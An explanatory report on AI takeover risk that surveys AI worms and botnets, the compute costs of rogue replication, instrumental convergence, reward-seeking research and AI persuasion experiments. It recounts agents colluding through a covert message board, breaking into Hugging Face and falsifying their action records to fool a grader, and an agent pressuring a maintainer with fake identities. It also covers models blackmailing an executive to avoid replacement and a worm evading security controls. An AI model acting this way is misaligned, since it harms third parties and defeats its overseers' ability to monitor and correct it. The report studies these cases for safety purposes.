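Botnets of household devices have lasted better, partly because few owners check whether devices such as cameras are being used in attacks. Mirai infected more than 65,000 devices on its first day in 2016 and more than 600,000 at its peak that November, according to 凤凰网's *阿莫迪所说的“僵尸网络”到底有多恐怖？* (2026), a Chinese explainer on the botnet forecast. The FBI caught Mirai's creators, but they had already published its code, and other criminals built on it. In March 2026 the United States, Germany and Canada acted together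 against four botnets that had infected more than three million devices in total.

In these cases defenders exploited something fixed, such as a known flaw, a predictable list of addresses or a careless line of code. An AI worm could have fewer fixed parts. The Toronto worm chose its attacks as it went, and several times it rewrote its own code to get around security controls on the test machines. Its makers therefore ran the containment controls from outside those machines, where the worm could not reach them.

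Patching may also protect people for less time, because a freely available model can use a repair to build an attack before most people have installed it. In a test that Bogaart and colleagues describe, the open-weight model GLM 5.3 studied repairs to the Firefox browser that had not yet reached users. It identified the flaws behind them and built working attacks on six versions for about $1,000 each. These attacks would not make a worm by themselves, because a browser attack usually requires somebody to open a malicious page.

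Agents can improvise ways to communicate too. OpenAI's agents turned a nearly abandoned German programmers' wiki into a message board, leaving about 18,000 posts under more than 3,700 identities (Franzen, 2026, *Anthropic CEO says AI swarm could ‘take over the entire Internet’*). Researchers later found at least ten more websites that the agents had used this way. Defenders could calculate Conficker's addresses and block them in advance, but they would have much more trouble predicting which of the internet's many editable pages a group of agents would choose.

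Unlike Conficker and Mirai, which ran on almost any machine they could infect, an AI worm needs GPUs somewhere, and defenders can look for them.

### Paying for compute

An AI system that rents its hardware needs money to pay for it but doesn't have to break into anything. Air and colleagues note that in 2024 the research group METR described "rogue replication", in which agents acquire resources and evade shutdown, as a distinct kind of threat. The prices they give can be used to estimate how much such agents would need to earn.

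Renting the single chip that runs Qwen3.6-27B costs $1 to $2 an hour, or about $9,000 to $17,500 a year. Renting the two H100s that run Qwen3.5-122B costs $5 to $8 an hour, or $44,000 to $70,000 a year. At the same price per chip, a trillion-weight model on 13 H100s would cost about $285,000 to $455,000 a year. To cover its rent, Qwen3.6-27B would need to earn at most slightly more than a full-time worker on the US federal minimum wage of $7.25 an hour, and it could work around the clock. If it earned twice its rent, it could pay for a second copy.

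Honest work might be hard to find, however, because a rogue agent would be competing with companies that legally sell the services of better models on more hardware. Fraud and extortion could pay more, but they create victims who complain and payments that police can trace. Ten thousand copies of the 27-billion-weight model would cost roughly $90 million to $175 million a year in rent, and the companies collecting it could freeze the accounts. A few hundred copies could hide more easily but would do less harm.

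The price of renting chips may also rise. *Is a compute crunch coming?* (Sevilla, 2026) finds that demand for AI output appears to be growing much faster than the supply of chips to produce it. If so, rogue agents would have to outbid paying customers, and owners would have more reason to watch for unauthorized use of their chips.

Stealing compute avoids the cost of renting it. Guan and colleagues stress that each new infection by their worm costs the attacker nothing. The infected machine's owner still pays for the electricity and loses the use of the machine, so the theft is easier to notice on a busy server than on a gaming computer that sits idle all day.

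Neither experiment tested whether an agent could support itself financially. Palisade supplied the machines for its chain, and the Toronto worm stole compute only inside a laboratory. METR's more recent *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* assesses the risk of rogue deployments among agents working inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, where money is not an obstacle because the company would pay for the hardware.

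### The dispute over the botnet forecast

Amodei based his forecast of a persistent, internet-wide botnet on the July attack on Hugging Face. According to Franzen's report of METR's findings, about 1,200 OpenAI agents had found a forbidden way to communicate, and about 700 of them took part in the attack. The agents also found a previously unknown flaw in the system meant to isolate them, which the Toronto worm never did.

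The July attack supports part of this forecast by showing that agents can find new flaws, divide up work and attack a real company. But OpenAI was running the agents for a test, with reduced safeguards, so they did not have to find hardware, pay for it or keep it while defenders hunted them. The attack is therefore only weak evidence that a swarm could make a botnet persistent.

Several security specialists rejected the forecast within days, as Sabin (2026) reports in *Anthropic's CEO thinks AI agents could hack the internet*. Numa Dhamani, head of machine learning at the security company iVerify, called taking over the entire internet nearly impossible and very expensive, even for AI agents. The internet is made up of many separate networks that use different technologies, so no single attack works everywhere. Greg Notch of the security company Expel called a malicious swarm "far-fetched"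 and complained that such stories leave out the steps between the idea and reality.

Rob T. Lee, chief AI officer at the SANS Institute, which trains security professionals, objected that a traditional botnet costs little to run once its devices are infected, whereas an AI swarm needs models and compute. If the swarm uses a commercial model, the provider can monitor the swarm and cut it off. If it uses an open-weight model, the attackers have to pay for compute. Lee described this dependence as "a clear leash" that defenders have never had.

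Lee is right that compute is a constraint, but both limits he describes are weaker than he suggests. Sabin also reports that Anthropic has seen attackers switch to open-weight models when Claude's safeguards got in their way. And attackers don't have to pay for compute if they can steal it, as the Toronto worm did. They still need to find enough suitable GPUs and keep control of them, which is a physical limit more than a financial one. This gets harder as the swarm grows and as its models get larger.

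Other specialists think the argument over total control leaves out the nearer danger. Rahul Madduluri, a co-founder of the security company Doppel, told Sabin that persistent swarms could already cause many billions of dollars in damage by compromising a few widely used software suppliers. Jack Nelson, security chief at the software company Ivanti, said a swarm "does not need to be perfect to be dangerous", because thousands of agents making adequate decisions very quickly could cause serious disruption.

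Dhamani and Madduluri can both be right, because Amodei combined two predictions in one sentence. Causing hundreds of billions of dollars in damage would not require control of the entire internet, but that prediction is still very ambitious. The NotPetya worm of 2017 caused more than $10 billion in damage, so even $200 billion would be about 20 times as much.

### What "taking over the internet" could mean

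Dhamani said it was more useful to ask what "take over" meant in practice. The mildest version is a very large botnet. Its controllers could send spam, steal information or direct enough traffic at a website to make it unreachable. In October 2016 the Mirai botnet attacked Dyn, a company that helped browsers find websites, and people in much of the United States lost access to popular services for hours. The rest of the internet kept working. An AI-run botnet of several million devices would cause a serious crime wave, but botnets of that size already exist.

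A more damaging attack would go through companies that many others depend on. Ortutay compares the danger to the faulty update that a security company sent out in 2024, which grounded flights and disrupted hospitals, banks and government offices. Microsoft estimated that the update crashed 8.5 million computers, less than 1 percent of all Windows machines. An attacker that got into such a supplier could do similar harm deliberately. In 2024 the supplier withdrew the update within hours and helped its customers recover, but an attacker would try to prevent that response.

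Full control would mean that people could use the internet only as far as the AI allowed. The AI would need to control the major cloud platforms, the systems that direct traffic and the systems that translate web addresses, all at once, and lock out the staff who run them. Those staff work for many organizations in many countries and can physically reach the equipment. Nothing in the experiments or in past outbreaks comes close to this kind of takeover, and Dhamani's objection applies most strongly to it.

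An AI could also become impossible to remove completely even if it controlled very little. The Conficker worm stayed on many machines long after its makers could no longer use it. Small open-weight models on gaming computers could persist in the same way, going quiet when defenders searched and spreading again later. In that limited sense, an AI might become impossible to shut down well before any takeover.

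The defenders would have AI too, and far more hardware to run it on. The 13,000 copies in Palisade's simulation would use only 26,000 H100s, less than 0.1 percent of the estimated world total. Governments could also order owners to switch machines off. These orders would work best against the largest models, which need racks of expensive chips in places that are easy to find. They would be least effective against small models scattered among millions of homes, where cutting the power would also cut off the residents.

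## Whether AI would spread or seize control without being told to

Palisade's agents and the Toronto worm spread because researchers told them to. People who fear a takeover expect a more advanced system to do such things without being told, and the argument for this predates any system capable of trying.

### Why different goals could lead to the same behavior

In *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), the computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued that advanced AI systems of almost any design would try to keep running, protect their goals from being changed and gain resources, unless their designers took care to prevent it. The philosopher Nick Bostrom developed the argument in a 2012 paper and in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. Researchers call the idea instrumental convergence, because systems with different final goals converge on the same means. For example, a system that aims to cure malaria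 and one that aims to win at chess can both use more computing power, and neither can work towards its goal once somebody switches it off. Either system could therefore have reason to gain resources and avoid being switched off without fearing death or wanting to dominate people.

Suppose an AI system's only goal is for a certain report to be sent. The chance of that is 90 percent if the system keeps running and 20 percent if someone switches it off, since a colleague may still send the report. If the system tries to block the shutdown and succeeds with probability *s*, the chance is 0.9*s* + 0.2(1 − *s*). This is more than 0.2 whenever *s* is above zero, so trying helps even when success is unlikely. But if a failed attempt would alarm people so much that they cancel the report, the chance is only 0.9*s*, and trying helps only if *s* is above about 22 percent.

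In the second case, a weak system would cooperate, and a stronger one with the same goal would resist. Good behavior in today's models is therefore limited evidence of how their successors will behave. The result also depends on the system having no goal other than the report. If it gave enough weight to doing what people ask, it would accept the shutdown however strong it was.

In 2021 Alexander Turner and colleagues proved a mathematical version of the argument. Roughly, if switching off leads to one outcome and staying on leaves 99 others open, switching off will be the best choice for only about one in a hundred randomly chosen goals. The proof covers systems that pursue their goals perfectly, which training does not produce, and developers don't choose goals at random.

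### What training rewards

The main objection is that a trained model may not have goals of this kind. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks, a grader (usually automated) scores the attempts, and training strengthens whatever led to high scores. What gets strengthened could be a collection of habits with no plan behind them. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, an essay on how training shapes behavior, treats a "motivation" as anything that favors actions expected to lead to a particular result. One of its examples is a motivation for code to have a closing bracket after an opening bracket, and a system with motivations like that has no reason to take over anything.

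Training can also produce a model that works out what its grader will reward and acts on it, which researchers call reward-seeking. *Alex Meinke's Shortform* (Meinke, 2026) distinguishes this from reward hacking, in which a system scores well through actions its designers did not intend. In one case of reward hacking, the boat in a racing game went round in circles collecting points. It wasn't seeking reward, because it had no concept of a grader. A reward-seeker may behave perfectly. For example, it might notice a way to cheat on a programming test but not use it because the grader would probably detect the cheating.

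Reward-seeking is hard to detect because a model trying to please its grader and one trying to do the job properly usually act alike. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), from Apollo Research and OpenAI, separated the two by changing what a model believed. The researchers generated thousands of fake memos, articles and transcripts and trained two copies of the same model on opposite sets. In one set, the grader rewarded finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership valued honesty, and in the other these preferences were swapped. If the two copies then behave differently, the model's beliefs about its grader are affecting what it does. Stating the preferences in a prompt would have been less reliable, because capable models sometimes recognize such a prompt as a test and choose whatever they think the testers want.

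The team applied the method to versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different points in one training run. In one task, the model had to either keep a promise of honesty to a supervisor or break it to finish the work. An earlier version broke the promise 40 percent of the time if the documents said the grader rewarded finishing, and 24 percent if they said it rewarded honesty. For a late version the figures were 87 and 9 percent, so the gap had grown from 16 to 78 percentage points.

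Højmark and colleagues also checked whether the late version had become more suggestible in general. They measured its trivial choices of programming style across 14 sets of coding tasks, and set other authorities against each other, such as users against OpenAI's leadership. The grader's influence grew over the training run, while the results of comparisons without a grader changed much less. This is good evidence that the training made this model more responsive to its grader in particular.

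The o3 versions tested had received no safety training, so they differed from the product that OpenAI sold. The tests covered mainly programming, and the trend was stronger on some tasks than on others. On December 4, vigji (2026), in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, reported failing to reproduce the effect on Olmo 3, an open model whose developers have published versions from before and after reinforcement learning. One failed replication on a different model doesn't overturn the o3 result, but it suggests that this kind of training does not always create reward-seekers.

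More varied training may make reward-seeking more likely. Suppose a model is trained on a thousand kinds of task, each with its own trick for scoring well. Working out what the grader rewards helps with all of them, so training strengthens that habit a thousand times as often as any single trick. *Physics of RL*, which studies a simplified mathematical model, finds that enough variety can make reward-seeking become dominant even if it is very rare at the start. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, sets out a more general framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. It predicts that more varied training with the same amount of compute favors strategies that work across many tasks, including reward-seeking. Companies have a strong commercial reason to vary the training because they want models that can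 do many kinds of work.

Reward-seeking is very different from trying to take over. A model may seek high scores for their own sake, or to keep its developers from changing some other goal. Højmark and colleagues' method cannot distinguish these two kinds of reward-seeking. The difference matters because a system that seeks a good score on today's task has little use for a data center next year, while one hiding another goal has a strong reason to behave well until it no longer has to. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* describes the misalignment of current models as increasingly like the first kind and "still somewhat incoherent". It also describes the first kind as dangerous, because systems that mainly seek high scores could contribute to people losing control.

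### The blackmail experiments of 2025

Before 2026, the best-known evidence that AI might act against people to protect itself came from *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), in which Anthropic gave 16 models from several developers control of an email account at a fictional company. The emails revealed that an executive planned to replace the model that afternoon and that he was having an affair. Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash each threatened to expose him in 96 percent of runs, though nobody had told them to.

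Critics called the experiment contrived, and Anthropic acknowledged that it was artificial. The researchers had put the threat and the secret next to each other and left the model few other ways to avoid replacement, so the model may have been continuing an obvious story. But Claude Opus 4 blackmailed the executive in 55 percent of the runs in which it wrote that the situation seemed real, and in only 6.5 percent of those in which it wrote that it was probably in a test. If it was only playing along with a test, it should have blackmailed more often when it wrote that it was probably in one.

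Anthropic later reported that its newer models, starting with Claude Haiku 4.5 in October 2025, no longer blackmail in this test. That is progress, though the test is famous and newer models are better at recognizing tests. Researchers can no longer conclude much from such an experiment alone, which is one reason they paid so much attention to the unplanned events of July 2026.

### The attack on Hugging Face

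The fullest outside account of the July attack is *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), by two members of METR and the chief scientist of Redwood Research. It traces the attack to a hacking test called ExploitGym, in which each agent had to break into a target program through one specified flaw and bring back a hidden piece of data as proof. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, which it meant to keep isolated from one another. About 95 percent of the agents that took part in the attack ran on an unreleased research model that OpenAI calls highly persistent. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a commercial model whose filters against hacking OpenAI had switched off for the test.

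ExploitGym's creators estimate that 30 to 40 percent of its tasks are impossible because the specified flaw cannot be used to break in. Agents given impossible tasks began looking for ways to cheat. On the evening of July 8, one of them found it could leave messages in an internal system that all the agents used, and it asked for help. Within a few hours, more than 50 agents were posting. By July 13, about 1,200 agents had sent more than 70,000 messages and files.

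The agents soon worked out how to produce the correct answers without doing the tasks. But they had read the paper describing ExploitGym, and they expected the grader to inspect the record of each agent's actions and reject answers obtained this way. They spent the following days trying to fool that inspection. OpenAI had not set one up, so the agents could have received full marks by submitting the answers they already had.

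The agents became fairly well organized. The one that had started the message board passed its notes to another agent with the same task and a larger computing budget, and this second agent began handing out work. Of 30 agents that the investigators picked at random, 9 had received assignments that traced back to this coordinator. Agents made rules about who could change shared files, and after one accidentally impersonated another, some began signing their messages cryptographically. The rules did not always work, and one agent announced a risky step and gave the others about 40 seconds to object.

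The agents targeted Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, to look for records of other ExploitGym runs and learn how the grading worked. On July 10 an agent found working login details exposed online. The next day agents broke into the company's servers and reached private data. More than 90 percent of the 533 agents then active on the message board joined the attack, and about 700 took part in total. Early on July 12 a large share of them stopped at the same time, probably because an outside process ended their runs. Hugging Face locked out the rest on July 13.

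Many of the agents recognized in their written reasoning that the attack was outside their task. To justify continuing, one wrote "task impossible, peers doing it". According to Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation*, only a handful of the 1,200 agents considered alerting OpenAI, and the investigators found none that alerted it. Some agents observed limits. One would not delete or restart Hugging Face's systems because of "huge ethical risks", and another vetoed a plan to email a real person.

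Agents also worked on falsifying the records of their own actions. At least 96 of the roughly 1,300 transcripts the investigators examined, about 7 percent, contain false entries. The false entries they found were all small trials of the technique. In the cases they saw, the agents wrote that they were trying to fool the automated grader, and none mentioned fooling people. The agents made little effort to disguise their reasoning, which showed the plan to anyone who read it.

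Wijk and colleagues had six days at OpenAI and far more material than they could read, so they relied on AI agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. The agents made mistakes that the investigators missed for some time, and the investigators could not rule out that the model had misled them. They also could not run the research model. OpenAI paid them no fee, but it gave them about $400,000 worth of free access to its models and could remove confidential details from the report. Wijk and colleagues acknowledge that some drafting and redaction decisions were influenced by their wish not to discourage other companies from inviting outsiders in, but they stand by their conclusions.

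The basic story is well supported, because the message board survived and the team could trace messages to the agents that wrote them. The investigation did not cover how training produced the behavior, whether it was part of a wider pattern, or whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. Those questions matter more to the dispute over AI takeover than the number of messages does.

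### Fake accounts in a British test

Less than two weeks later, between July 25 and 28, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) ran hacking challenges 122 times with several models. In 10 of those runs, agents acted without permission against real people or organizations, according to an AISI statement quoted in Constellation Research's *UK's AISI finds 19 instances*. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 of them by Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.

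In the most serious case, an agent submitted malicious code to a real open-source project, then created fake online identities to press the maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused. Out-Law reported that AISI knew of no resulting harm but said it had never before seen unprompted deception this severe aimed at a real person.

The testers had made mistakes here too. They had set tasks with no apparent solution, which AISI thinks pushed the models toward more extreme methods. According to Cyber Daily, they also had not forbidden the models to deceive people, because they assumed alignment training made this unnecessary. Obsolete's *The British Government's AI Security Institute Also Lost Control* points out that the summer's incidents all happened during hacking tests with safeguards deliberately off. It describes AISI's case as less worrying in some ways, because AISI had given the agents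 internet access on purpose and caught the problem faster.

In October AISI published *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*, a study in which it replayed the scenario. Telling Mythos 5 that the target was a real person with no connection to the test did not lower the rate of attacks. When asked separately, the model often said that such an attack would be harmful. So at least in this scenario, neither mistaking the target for part of the test nor ignorance of the harm explains the behavior. Anthropic called the conduct "a severe form of dishonesty" in its own assessment that month.

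Newer Claude models attacked less often in the replays. Their outputs also stated more often that the models were being tested, so it is unclear how much of the improvement would carry over to real work.

Behavior this serious seems to be rare. After its own four incidents, Anthropic had Claude review 9.2 million transcripts from earlier tests that showed signs of internet access, and found no other case as bad. In those four incidents, Claude's instructions wrongly stated that it was in a simulation, so the incidents are weaker evidence of bad intent than the AISI case. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues tested whether four leading models would sabotage safety research while working as coding assistants in an AI company. They found no confirmed instance. But this earlier study did not test Mythos 5, and a low rate is less reassuring when a company launches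 tens of thousands of agents at once.

### Negligence or misaligned collective action

Misra and Guerrero-Saade, as Ortutay reported, blame poor security and the rewards used in training. Much of the evidence fits this explanation. Both incidents began with tasks the models could not complete as instructed. OpenAI also had a warning in late June, when other agents gained administrator access to the same internal system, and on July 4 their heavy use of it caused an outage. OpenAI paused some tests, replaced the system and resumed on July 7. The incentives explain why agents focused on the grader, why they tried to falsify the records they expected it to read, and why they chose Hugging Face rather than another company.

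The incentives explain the cooperation less well. Agents repeatedly took risks with their own tasks to gather information that could help only others. Some set up monitoring that would report on the grader after their own runs had ended, and one wrote that doing so "would be altruistic". A system that only maximized its own score would not do this. Misra traces even the communication to rewards, and a researcher told the investigators that training had taught agents to collaborate in certain cases, but the investigators did not look into this claim. If training is the cause, the agents carried a useful habit into a situation where OpenAI did not want it.

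Calling it misaligned collective action explains the sacrifices, the division of labor, the silence toward OpenAI, and how the group did things that the investigators doubt a single agent of similar ability could have done. But the term can suggest more unity than there was. Agents quarreled, overwrote each other's work and spread false theories, and activity fell sharply once the coordinators stopped. Misconduct also doesn't require a group, since the Mythos 5 agent invented its fake supporters by itself.

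The two readings are compatible, as the o3 experiments suggest. Whether a late version of that model was honest depended largely on what it believed the grader rewarded. Such a model does what training taught it, as Misra says, and it will also act against its developers' wishes whenever it thinks that will score better. The readings differ on how far better security and tests would help. Working tasks and proper isolation would probably have prevented both incidents, but they would not change a model that breaks its promises when it expects a reward for doing so. That model might do the same in ordinary work, where nobody has planned for an attack.

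### Power as a means

As Omohundro's argument would predict, the July agents gained login details, internet access and control of other people's machines in pursuit of a test score. This is evidence that a modest goal can lead a system to acquire power nobody offered it.

These incidents are not evidence that the agents sought power for its own sake. The main coordinator was looking for a possible connection between Hugging Face's systems and the ExploitGym targets, and it seemed to stop pursuing this when other agents found none. When Hugging Face canceled the stolen credentials, some agents waited, and one posted a note telling the others the login no longer worked. The Mythos 5 agent was trying to get its code accepted so it could complete a challenge. Neither investigation reported an agent copying its own model to outside hardware to keep running after the test.

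The agents did not put their own survival first either. Several agreed to experiments that would probably end their runs or make them fail. One, which expected the grader to reject it anyway, reasoned that its prospects were "maybe already near zero" and that sacrifice was therefore rational. This fits the convergence argument, which predicts that a system will protect itself only while that serves its goal, so an agent that has already lost its chance of a good score would have no reason to protect itself.

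How much power a system tries to gather may therefore depend on how ambitious and long-lasting its goal is. A test score is a limited, short-term goal, and neither incident shows the lasting goals that Cotra's scenario requires. But companies are giving agents longer assignments, and an agent told to increase a firm's profits indefinitely would always have a use for more money, access or computing power.

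## How well AI changes people's minds in experiments

The agents that attacked Hugging Face could steal login details, but an AI system that needed a vote, a donation or an official's signature would have to persuade a person to provide it. Researchers have tested persuasion on a much larger scale than replication, with more than 100,000 participants in the main experiments published since 2025. In all of these experiments, the researchers decided what the AI would argue for, so the results show what AI can do when told to persuade.

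### How researchers measure persuasion

In a typical experiment, people rate their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100, and a computer randomly assigns each person to one of two groups. One group talks with an AI instructed to change their minds. The other, the control group, talks with an AI about something unrelated. Everyone then rates the statement again. To take invented numbers, if average agreement rises from 45 to 58 in the first group and from 45 to 46 in the control group, the persuasive effect is 12 points. Random assignment makes the groups alike on average, so a news story that breaks during the experiment affects both equally.

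An average effect of 12 points may mean that everyone moved a little or that a few people moved a long way. It does not mean that 12 percent of people changed sides, since someone who moves from 20 to 32 still disagrees. Opinions can also drift back, so some researchers ask again weeks or months later. Some also measure actions that require a sacrifice, such as giving up money, because people can state an opinion without giving anything up.

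Some participants may report more agreement just to be polite. Researchers cannot detect this by comparing them with a control group, because nobody argues with the control group. This matters less in comparisons between AI and human persuaders, since people can be polite to both.

### AI against debate champions

*AI Systems Out-Persuade Expert Humans* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports the most demanding comparison of AI with human persuaders. The researchers, most of whom work at the University of Oxford or the UK AI Security Institute, ran four experiments between October 2025 and May 2026, covering 18,978 text conversations with 6,923 people. In the first three, participants discussed one of ten British policy questions, such as whether to keep the monarchy or raise the state pension age. A conversation typically lasted 14 minutes, and the researchers did not tell participants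 whether they were talking to a person or a machine.

The human persuaders ranged from ordinary members of the public to world champions. The team found gifted amateurs by holding a four-round tournament with 1,154 people and inviting roughly the top tenth. The 56 elite debaters had all reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition. They chose the issues, had three weeks' notice and about eight hours of paid research, and competed for a top prize of £1,000. The professional canvassers came from a fundraising firm and had typically held about 10,000 such conversations.

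| Persuader | Number | Average effect (points) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary recruits | 132 | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 |
| Best of the tournament | 87 | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 43 | 9.7 |
| AI | 6 models | 12.9 |

AI outperformed the elite debaters by 4.6 points (95 percent confidence interval 3.1 to 6.1). None of the 275 people who tried to persuade others in the first two experiments had an estimated effect above the AI average. Forty-three debaters returned for coaching, in which they practiced against the AI that had beaten them and could see what it would have written at any point in their old conversations. They improved by about a point, which could be due to chance.

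The AI's replies averaged 294 words and arrived almost at once, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about 95 seconds. When the researchers held the AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed, it lost its advantage over the coached debaters and argued about as well as a champion, but nobody would impose those limits outside a laboratory.

The setting favored the AI in some ways. The human persuaders could not paste in prepared text or type while waiting for a reply, and canvassers normally talk to people rather than type. The persuaders were also strangers to the people they were persuading, so the result may not apply to a friend, a doctor or anyone else people already trust.

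### Raising real money

In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. Claude Opus 4.6 competed with 18 canvassers from Appco UK, a company whose team had raised £824,297 for the same charity between 2016 and 2023. In the results published in June, people who talked to Claude gave 17.2 pence more than the control group, and those who talked to a canvasser gave 6.4 pence more. The widely repeated finding that AI was nearly three times as effective as professionals comes from these figures. In the November revision, they are 21.3 and 6.6 pence, a ratio of more than three to one.

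The ratio is uncertain because the canvassers' effect, as estimated in the June version, could plausibly be anywhere from zero to about 13 pence. The difference between Claude and the canvassers is better established, at 10.8 pence in the June version, with an interval of 6.4 to 15.1. Claude persuaded more people to give and got larger gifts from those who gave.

In September 2026 the researchers contacted the participants again. The AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 after five to ten months. Participants in the donation experiment received another £1, and the earlier conversation no longer had a detectable effect on how much they gave. The human persuaders' effects had faded substantially too.

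These results only partly test Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction about AI persuading people to act against their own interests. AI has now outperformed trained people at changing political opinions and raising small donations, but giving a few pence to a children's charity is very different from, say, handing savings to a fraudster.

### What makes a chatbot persuasive

An earlier and much larger study, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *Science*, December 2025), examined what makes AI persuasive. It tested 19 models on 76,977 British adults, across 707 political issues. With so many participants, the researchers could change one feature at a time and measure the difference.

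| Change | Gain in persuasive effect (points) |
| --- | --- |
| Holding a conversation instead of showing a 200-word message | 2.9 to 3.6 |
| Using ten times as much computing power in training | 1.6 |
| Using the March 2025 version of GPT-4o instead of the August 2024 one | 3.5 |
| Adding a second model that picks the most persuasive reply (open-weight models) | 2.3 |
| Telling the model to rely on facts and evidence | 2.3 |
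| Giving the model personal information about the participant | 0.4 |

The second model had learned from 56,283 earlier conversations to predict how much a reply would persuade someone. The first model drafted at least 12 replies for each turn, and the second chose among them. *Artificial Influence* (Burtell and Woodside, 2023) had anticipated something like this, comparing it to a team of speechwriters whose client picks the speech most likely to work. The method raised the persuasive effect of Llama 3.1 8B, an open-weight model small enough to run on a laptop, from about 6 points to 9, which was at least as good as the older GPT-4o. Restricting the leading commercial models would therefore not prevent a determined propagandist from using persuasive AI.

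Model size mattered less than many people had feared. Hackenburg and colleagues predicted from their results that a model trained with 100 times the computing power of the leading models of the time would be only 3.2 points more persuasive. Later results are consistent with a slow rise. The March 2025 GPT-4o had an effect of 11.8 points, and the newer group of models in the 2026 contest averaged 12.9. The comparison is rough because the two studies used different issues and instructions, but it shows nothing like Claude's rapid improvement in Palisade's replication tests.

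The number of factual claims a model made best predicted how persuasive it was. Each extra claim in a conversation was associated with a gain of about 0.3 points, and the number of claims accounted for 44 percent of the explainable variation between versions of the experiment. In the 2026 contest, too, those who made more claims persuaded more, across people and machines. The AI made about 37 checkable claims per conversation at full speed and about 12 when the researchers slowed it down. Neither study proves that the facts themselves changed people's minds, because an instruction to use more evidence can also change a reply's length and tone.

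Smaller experiments have not always found that conversation helps. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) found that interactive messages were not clearly more persuasive than a generic one. The *Science* study was far larger and found an advantage of 41 to 52 percent for conversation with two different models, so its result deserves more weight.

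### Voters and candidates

In a study that *Nature* published at the same time, Hause Lin and colleagues tested AI on a harder problem, changing people's preferences between presidential candidates. *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025) summarizes the results. More than 2,300 Americans exchanged three rounds of messages with a chatbot that argued for either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump before the 2024 election. Support for the chatbot's candidate rose by about 2 to 3 points out of 100, and about a third of that effect remained a month later. By one realistic estimate, political advertising shifts vote choices by less than one percentage point.

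The chatbots were more persuasive with people who opposed the candidate they promoted than with supporters, and more persuasive when they discussed policies than personalities. In a related experiment on a Massachusetts proposal to legalize psychedelic drugs, the effect reached double digits. Most voters probably had firmer views about Trump and Harris than about psychedelic drugs, which would explain the larger effect. If so, AI influences people most on questions they have thought little about, which include most of the technical decisions that governments make.

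Lin's team also ran experiments around the 2025 elections in Canada and Poland. They compared 27 rhetorical strategies, and supplying facts was again among the strongest predictors of success. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) found in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* that one openly persuasive conversation moved opinions by 0.36 standard deviations, about a third of the typical spread in people's answers. The immediate effect of a single conversation is therefore well established.

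### Changing minds and prompting action

Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI can get people to act, as well as change their opinions. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, they had AI models ask British adults to sign real petitions on causes such as nuclear disarmament and animal welfare. To be counted, participants had to go to another website, enter their name and email address, and finish signing. Conversations averaged seven minutes. Compared with the control group, the AI raised signing by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second. The two experiments had 14,779 participants in total.

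The versions of the AI that changed opinions most were not the ones that got the most signatures. Across 15 combinations of model and approach in the first experiment, the correlation between the two effects was practically zero (0.05). The fact-heavy strategy that works well on opinions was the least effective of eight at producing signatures, though it still added 16.2 points. The most effective was a mixed strategy, which added 23.7 points by letting the model choose among emotional appeals, small commitments, concrete plans and other techniques.

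The AI changed opinions mainly among people who had not supported the cause, but it got signatures mainly from people who already did. An experiment that measures only opinions would not detect this effect on supporters. In the donation contest, Claude used facts about what a gift would achieve, and participants rated it above the canvassers on emotional appeal and five other techniques that its instructions had not mentioned. The number of facts may therefore explain less of its success with donations than of its success with opinions.

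### Personalization, patience and apparent neutrality

Tailoring arguments to each person showed little benefit in two studies, although many people expected AI to persuade this way. In the *Science* study, models received participants' initial views and, in some versions, their age, politics and other details. Every method of tailoring the researchers tried added less than one point. Argyle and colleagues also found no clear benefit.

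Other research points the other way. *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment in which people debated either another person or GPT-4, and some of the human and AI debaters received personal details about their opponent. With those details, GPT-4's odds of shifting an opponent's opinion were 81 percent higher than a human debater's, according to eWeek's *'Fascinating and Terrifying'*. That experiment had 900 participants, compared with nearly 77,000 in the *Science* study, and an increase in odds can mean a modest change in average opinion. Personalization probably helps a little. It might help more if a model had years of somebody's private messages, which none of these experiments provided.

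Burtell and Woodside thought that AI's "unlimited social stamina" would give it an advantage over people, who run out of patience. The experiments have hardly tested this, because a quarter of an hour is too short to tire anyone. AI won the 2026 contest even though there was no sign that the human persuaders became less effective as they held more conversations, so it can win without greater stamina. A patient manner is also not enough by itself. In the *Science* study, models that used deep canvassing, a technique of first drawing out the participant's views at length, persuaded less than models with no particular strategy.

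An AI does not need to appear neutral to change people's views, though people may trust it more if it seems to have no stake in the argument. Lin's participants knew that the AI would try to persuade them, as Nature Asia notes, and it changed their views anyway. In the 2026 contest, participants did not know for certain that they were talking to an AI, so its advantage cannot have depended on being labelled as one. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) tested warnings that people read before a conversation, and in one experiment some participants also learned their particular chatbot's goal. The warnings gave some protection, which suggests that people argue back more when they know the AI's goal.

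### Persuasion, manipulation and false claims

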